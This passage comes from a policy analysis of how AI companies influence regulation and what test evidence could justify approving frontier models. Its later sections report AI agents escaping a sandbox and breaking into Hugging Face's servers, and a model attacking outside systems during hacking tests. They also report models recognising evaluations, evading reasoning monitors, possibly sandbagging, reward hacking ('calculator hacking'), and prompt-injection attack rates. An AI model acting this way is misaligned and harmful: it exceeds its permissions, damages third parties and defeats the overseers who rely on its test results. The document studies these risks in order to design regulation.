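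The Commission also hired three outside organisations to help run the process, and all three had ties to developers. The consultancy Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services and works with several model developers. The think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and summarised written comments, which could have let them play down some objections, though nobody has shown that they did. The campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

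### What changed between drafts

The clearest changes came between the second draft (December 2024) and the third (March 2025). The table shows three changes that Corporate Europe Observatory identified.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration", which developers need to assess only in some circumstances |
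| Training data bought or obtained from others | Developers carry out copyright checks | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibited uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence that companies altered the outcome. Google and Microsoft had asked for it in identical wording, and the next draft included it. The final code also omits discrimination from its list of specified systemic risks, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

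But some officials already wanted changes similar to those the companies were pushing for. The Commission wanted to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The American government was also pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules. Any of these pressures could have produced the same draft. The experts did not publish a reason for each change, so outsiders cannot tell which argument persuaded them.

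Whether the public lost is also debatable. Companies argued that the code went beyond the AI Act. Some risks may be easier to judge in a finished product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, than in the model underneath it. Civil society participants replied, in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025), that the Act makes developers assess every systemic risk, even if other companies also have duties to deal with it. The two sides disagree about what the law requires, and under Carpenter and Moss's test the law is a good place to look for the public interest. A member of the European Parliament later complained about possible discrepancies between the Act and the code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission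 to explain them more clearly.

The companies had resisted outside testing, but the final code generally requires independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft reduced transparency, which smaller companies rely on when they build on others' models. Project DisCo, a technology trade association's blog, complained that the drafting "went off track early in the process".

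### Who signed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's page on the finished code, lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", did not sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

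Because the code was voluntary, companies could bargain by threatening not to sign. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so officials had to concede enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using, since it could make the code generally valid without any signatures and every developer would still have to obey the Act. Companies could not threaten to opt out of a compulsory approval rule, though they could still threaten to keep their models out of the market.

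### What policy experts see in Washington

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about how companies were influencing American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Carson Ezell had also co-written *An FDA for AI*.

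The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. The table shows the six that came up most often, and also donations.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials at meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
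| Academic capture | Companies' money and computing power affect what academics study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to executives because of their prestige or expertise | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor coverage or build close ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies fund candidates or offer favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

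Companies can set the agenda without asking for favours. For example, they told policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race, or published their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for a law. One former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, where officials were at a disadvantage.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them said the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This fits Moss and Carpenter's suspicion that companies today more often try to weaken regulation than to use it against rivals.

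The interviews show what informed people believed, but they don't measure what companies achieved. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and showing them a list may have prompted some of the answers. A channel that 15 experts mentioned could have less effect than one that four mentioned. The interviews are also almost three years old and took place before Congress had a detailed bill to debate. None of the experts then thought companies were seeking influence through the design of a regulator, but in 2026 several chief executives backed an industry-funded regulator.

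Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, concluding that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. They also count companies' disputed interpretations of copyright and privacy law as capture. That definition is much broader than Carpenter and Moss's, and a company can break a law without having influenced the people who wrote it.

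### Lobbying and election spending

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These figures measure lobbying effort rather than its results, and a company may spend more because it faces more proposed legislation.

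Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Both efforts are attempts at influence, but they also show that developers disagree, so a regulator that pleased one developer might anger another.

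A threat of political spending can influence officials before any money is spent. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would back candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules on general-purpose AI.

Technology companies lobbied against New York's RAISE Act and may have helped weaken it. Before signing it in December 2025, the governor negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments may also reflect the governor's wish to match California's law more closely.

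### Officials with ties to the industry

In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ethics waivers that let him legally work on both subjects while keeping some of his technology investments. Sacks opposed strict AI regulation. He may have done so because of his investments or because he thought such regulation was bad policy, and the waivers aren't evidence for either motive.

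The EU has a similar dispute. In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy, although he chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI. He also sat on the boards of an investment fund and a company that supplies power to data centres. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), a statement from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. The group wants the Commission to cancel the appointment. So far the case shows a conflict of interest and possibly privileged access, but not a decision that favoured Siemens.

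Staff also move between developers and government testers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves give companies useful contacts and governments expertise they would struggle to find elsewhere.

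Nobody could test these moves for favouritism as Tabakovic and Wollmann did at the patent office, because neither testing institute approves or refuses models. If CAISI gained a veto, its staff would have much more to offer a future employer.

### OpenAI's draft of its own rules

On June 2, 2026, the week Congress received the draft Great American AI Act, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal regulation. The plan would make CAISI a permanent agency and require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. But CAISI's role would only be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

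This gives developers a reason to want a weak CAISI. A company that disliked the evaluations could lobby to keep the agency's budget small, then wait for the deadline to pass. The blueprint asks Congress for enough money and competitive salaries, which would reduce the problem. A stricter law could also extend the deadline if a staff shortage caused the delay.

The blueprint contains some real burdens for OpenAI, including yearly outside audits, whistleblower protections and public disclosure of CAISI's findings. It also calls for Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that Congress could override those laws immediately, while reliable tests and qualified assessors would take years to develop. ARI makes the same objection about timing to the FRONTIER Act. Khan also notes that CAISI would develop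 some of the measurements together with the companies it was measuring.

OpenAI was now asking for less regulation than Sam Altman had in 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency, and less than Anthropic did eight days later in its FAA-style plan. The two companies' plans would put very different limits on their own products, so it is hard to treat the industry as a single lobby.

The blueprint is an attempt to influence AI rules, but there is little sign that it has changed the outcome. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does not require CAISI to evaluate models before release and lets the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. It also omits the whistleblower protection that OpenAI supported. The bill would override some state laws, as OpenAI wanted, but its sponsors had already proposed broader preemption in their June draft.

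### Safety-focused funders

People who fear catastrophic risks from AI also spend money to influence policy. Wei and colleagues studied only companies, but the same test applies to these funders.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for fellows to work in congressional offices, some of them on AI. Technology companies including Google and Microsoft have also helped fund congressional staff who work on AI. In both cases the funder gains access, or at least a sympathetic listener, and the office gains expertise it could not otherwise afford. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so safety funders and industry funders are not always clearly separate.

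In California, an organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators adopted several of them, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. The governor then vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but he gave his own reasons, including that the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

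Safety funders usually don't profit from a stricter rule the way a company profits from a weaker one. They can still be wrong about the risks, and their grants can make officials hear one view more often than others. If a future AI regulator accepted fellows or took advice from grant-funded experts, it would need to disclose who paid them, whether a developer or a foundation.

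## What evidence could justify approving an AI model

Outsiders can judge whether a company's influence has distorted an approval only if they know what evidence should have been required. Drug regulators took decades to work out what evidence to require. An AI regulator would have to start with tests that are only a few years old, and many models can detect that they are being tested.

### Five conditions for approval

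Carpenter and Ezell asked which conditions make approval regulation workable for drugs, and doubted in 2024 that frontier AI met them yet. The table groups these conditions under five headings and updates them.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | Each application covers a particular molecule. | Developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools. |
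| Identifiable firms | A known company sponsors each application. | Few companies train frontier models, but anyone can modify an open one. |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. | Nobody has a full list of possible harms, and the worst have never happened. |
| Observable testing | Companies register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people. | Developers run most tests privately and decide what outsiders see. |
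| Enforceable limits | Insurers rarely pay for unapproved drugs, so a secret launch would fail. | Developers can use unreleased models internally, and nobody can recall an open one. |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to define the product. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, along with a system card, which describes the model's safety tests. By the end of the month, the company had added two related models and a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, according to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had also corrected some health results because it had set up the tests wrongly.

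The way testers set up a model also affects how safe it appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. An approval would therefore have to cover a model together with its tools and safeguards. Developers already reassess their models after some updates. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it checked whether the new versions had crossed its risk threshold for AI self-improvement.

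The small number of frontier developers makes approval easier. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies selling computing power could notice a large training run even if the developer did not disclose it. But these advantages don't apply to people who modify open models. A regulator could review an open model before its developer published the weights, but it could not review every version that others made afterwards.

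Observing the tests would take many more staff than governments now have. AI developers face nothing like the oversight that banks do. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and that banks report hundreds of indicators every quarter.

### Harm before release

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Agents running on it escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to pass the test. An OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

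A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, before its staff can use them internally. A regulator could impose a similar requirement. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs.

A review before training would have less evidence than a later one, because the model wouldn't exist yet and couldn't be tested. Approval of the training run would have to depend on the developer's security and its plans for containing the model. Approval for internal use could also draw on tests of the model.

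### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A model's score is roughly the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among the closed models, the newest from each company scored highest.

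The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would notice one unprompted or behave differently if it did.

Tests of Astra provide some evidence on whether models notice, without prompting, that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra was aligned.

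Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it could apparently reach the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and tried to attack outside systems. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had concluded this, the test overstated the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies broke the rules after wrongly concluding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

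Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it is hard to predict real-world risks from laboratory tests even when models don't make this distinction. A regulator could still use such tests, but it should give less weight to a finding of no dangerous abilities if the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

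### Kinds of safety evidence

A regulator could draw on several kinds of evidence, each of which requires different access.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack | A model may fail because testers didn't try hard enough or because it held back | The final model without safeguards, its written reasoning and enough computing power |
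| Safeguard tests | How hard it is to get dangerous help from the finished product | Attackers may find methods that testers missed | The product as customers will get it, and records of earlier attacks |
| Safety case | Whether the evidence as a whole supports a specific claim about safety | One false assumption can undermine the argument | The underlying test records and a chance to question staff |
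| Staged release | How the model behaves with a limited group of real users | Rare harms may not appear, and early users may be untypical | Usage data and the power to stop a wider release |
| Incident data | Which harms have already happened | The evidence arrives after the harm, and developers may miss or hide it | Prompt reports and access to logs |

Capability tests give firmer evidence of danger than of safety. A model that breaks into a well-defended system clearly has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. Tests also go out of date. When Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra solved some of the tasks by finding two flaws that nobody had reported.

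OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the level in its safety framework that requires safeguards even for internal use, and released the model with extra protections. The decision to approve a model like this depends mainly on safeguard tests. The evaluator Gray Swan tried to redirect Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. It estimated a success rate of 8.5 percent when attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's previous model. A regulator would have to specify the number of attempts, because attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try more times.

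A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines how they could work for frontier AI. For example, a developer might claim that its model won't sabotage a customer's software. The developer could support this with evidence that the model rarely tries to, and that a system monitoring the model's written reasoning would catch it if it tried.

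Setting out the argument lets a reviewer challenge its weakest assumption, which here is that the model's written reasoning reveals its plans. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. OpenAI also admitted, in a passage quoted by the AI newsletter Transformer, that if the model secretly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A reviewer could therefore reject the monitoring part of the safety case and ask for other evidence.

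Staged release can supply evidence that no laboratory test can, but only if the developer carries out the studies it promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI regulator could avoid this by giving provisional approvals an expiry date, so that a developer would have to produce the promised evidence to keep selling the model.

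### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A model that never fails in 3,000 independent trials could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

At ten million uses a day, that limit would allow 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. The real number of failures might be far lower than the limit, but the trials can't establish that.

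The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't all test the same thing. Testing 3,000 versions of one question provides much less information than testing 3,000 different conversations. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, even a very large number of trials could be misleading.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a more realistic method developed at OpenAI. Researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted how often the model misbehaved and compared this with its behavior after release.

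The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. But it badly underestimated a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 35.2. At ten million replies a day, that would mean 3,520 cases a day instead of the predicted 170.

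The method can also miss new kinds of misbehaviour if they are rare. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003 percent, which would still be 300 cases a day at the same level of use. Reviewers could apply the method without a company's private data, since public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful predictions.

Counting failures works best for harms that are common and limited. If a single failure could help someone kill thousands of people, even 30 million clean trials might not be enough. The regulator would need evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that several independent safeguards would each have to fail before anyone could use that ability.

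### Passing by trying again

A developer could also get a clean result by repeating a test until the model passes. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5 percent of the time. In 20 independent attempts, the model has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A regulator who saw only that pass would be misled.

Developers might get a false pass without deliberately cheating if they try several versions of a model, prompt or scoring method and submit the one that looks best. To prevent this, the regulator could require them to register each test in advance, including the pass mark and the number of attempts, and to report every result. If it allowed 20 attempts, it could limit the chance of a false pass to 0.25 percent per attempt, which would keep the overall chance just below 5 percent.

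Williams and colleagues' work shows the value of preregistration. They registered three hypotheses and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results for GPT-5.4. The data did not support one hypothesis, that their method would beat assuming each type of misbehaviour stayed as common as before. A company that chose which results to report afterwards could have left that comparison out.

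Registration would have to allow exploratory testing, because testers often find a new danger by following up something unexpected. Developers could report such discoveries separately. A test devised after the results were known could then count as evidence of danger, but not as a pass.

### When an unsafe product is worth submitting

Economists and statisticians have built mathematical models of approval, in which a company decides whether to pay for tests and a regulator decides what result is good enough. According to Carpenter and Ezell, these models suggest that companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. The models can also show when a company would gain from submitting a product it knows to be bad.

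*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company with a drug that it knows doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of useless drugs. If approval would bring in $100 million, the company can expect only $5 million from running the trial, so it won't run one. If approval would bring in $1 billion, it can expect $50 million and will apply. If useless drugs outnumber good ones in trials by 20 to 1 and the trials pass 80 percent of the good ones, 56 percent of approved drugs will be useless.

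In general, a bad product is not worth submitting only if:

**false-pass rate < cost of testing ÷ profit from approval**

Suppose an AI developer would spend $10 million on tests and earn $5 billion from a new model if it were approved. To deter the developer from submitting a model it knew to be unsafe, the tests would have to pass fewer than 0.2 percent of unsafe models. If they passed 5 percent, they would have to cost $250 million to have the same effect.

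Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of FDA standards, assuming trials cost $50 million in total and approval brings $10 billion. If both of two trials must succeed, a company that submits a placebo loses $44 million on average. If one success is enough, it gains $444 million. The FDA usually demands more than that, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

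The calculation assumes that the company knows its product is bad and cares only about money. The threat of lawsuits or a damaged reputation would make a bluff less attractive, but a developer that believes its dangerous model is safe won't be deterred. A practical problem is that nobody knows the false-pass rate of most AI safety tests. A regulator could estimate it by having researchers train models with hidden dangerous behaviour and seeing how many pass.

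Bates and colleagues also propose an alternative to a yes-or-no decision, in which the company receives a licence to earn profit up to its testing costs multiplied by a score for the strength of its evidence. A company that spent $10 million on testing and scored 30 could earn up to $300 million. By design, a bad product's score averages no more than 1, so a company with a bad product could expect at best to recover its costs. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results come in.

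Staged release of an AI model could work in a similar way, with the regulator allowing more users as the evidence improved. But limiting a developer's profit doesn't necessarily limit the harm, because one malicious customer could cause a disaster.

### How a weak standard hides influence

These calculations assume that the regulator applies its standard honestly. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), for example, the regulator announces a pass mark in advance and cannot change it, but real officials can often be persuaded to change theirs. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of Carpenter's paper with Ezell, lists capture as an open question for AI.

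If the standard is too low, a dangerous model can pass even when officials follow every rule. Outsiders who compare the decision with the standard will find nothing wrong, even if companies lobbied for the low standard. To detect that influence, they would have to examine how officials chose the standard.

A vague standard makes influence over individual decisions hard to detect. Officials could approve one company's model, refuse another's with the same results, and defend both choices. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at Astra's launch that the company would not let its ability to monitor models decline "beyond a certain level". Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear what that level was. If a regulator used the same words, nobody could show that it had broken its promise. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk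 leaves similar room for judgement.

Deadlines can undo a strict burden of proof. If a developer can release its model once the regulator runs out of time, as OpenAI proposed for CAISI's evaluations, the developer benefits when the evidence is inconclusive. Developers would then also benefit from lobbying to keep the agency short of money, and no approval decision would show that influence. If a missed deadline meant refusal, politicians could block models by leaving the agency short of staff. The law could instead require the agency to issue a written decision by the deadline and let the developer ask a court to order one if the agency was late.

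Published reasons let outsiders compare how a regulator treats different companies, but only if the standard is clear. If the law required only that a model be "acceptably safe", officials could publish a long explanation and outsiders still couldn't tell whether a rival would have been treated the same way.

### The case against demanding proof of safety

Nobody can prove a general-purpose model is safe, because people can use it in countless ways and a regulator can test only for harms that someone has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare such tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a large enough fall in house prices. If the law demanded proof of safety, officials would have to refuse every model or make exceptions at their own discretion, which would invite the influence that approval is supposed to resist.

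Refusing approval also has drawbacks. A model that can find software flaws can help defenders fix them, and keeping it off the market may achieve little if an equally capable open model is already available. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

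These are good arguments against requiring proof of safety, but approval doesn't have to require it, just as the FDA doesn't require drugs to be free of side effects. An AI regulator could set maximum failure rates for a few named dangers and specify how hard testers must try to cause them. If the results were inconclusive, it could allow a limited release with stronger safeguards. Several developers did something like this voluntarily in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

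The regulator could also judge a new model by how much danger it adds to that posed by existing models. This would avoid pointless refusals, but the regulator would have to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release. Otherwise it could approve a long series of small increases in risk that added up to a large one.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as mandatory reporting, but they recognise that the first severe accident might be irreversible. That risk is a reason to start requiring approval for the most dangerous abilities before the tests are fully reliable. Current tests can justify refusing a model that has demonstrated such an ability and has weak safeguards. They provide much less support for declaring a model safe, so passing them should lead only to provisional approval.
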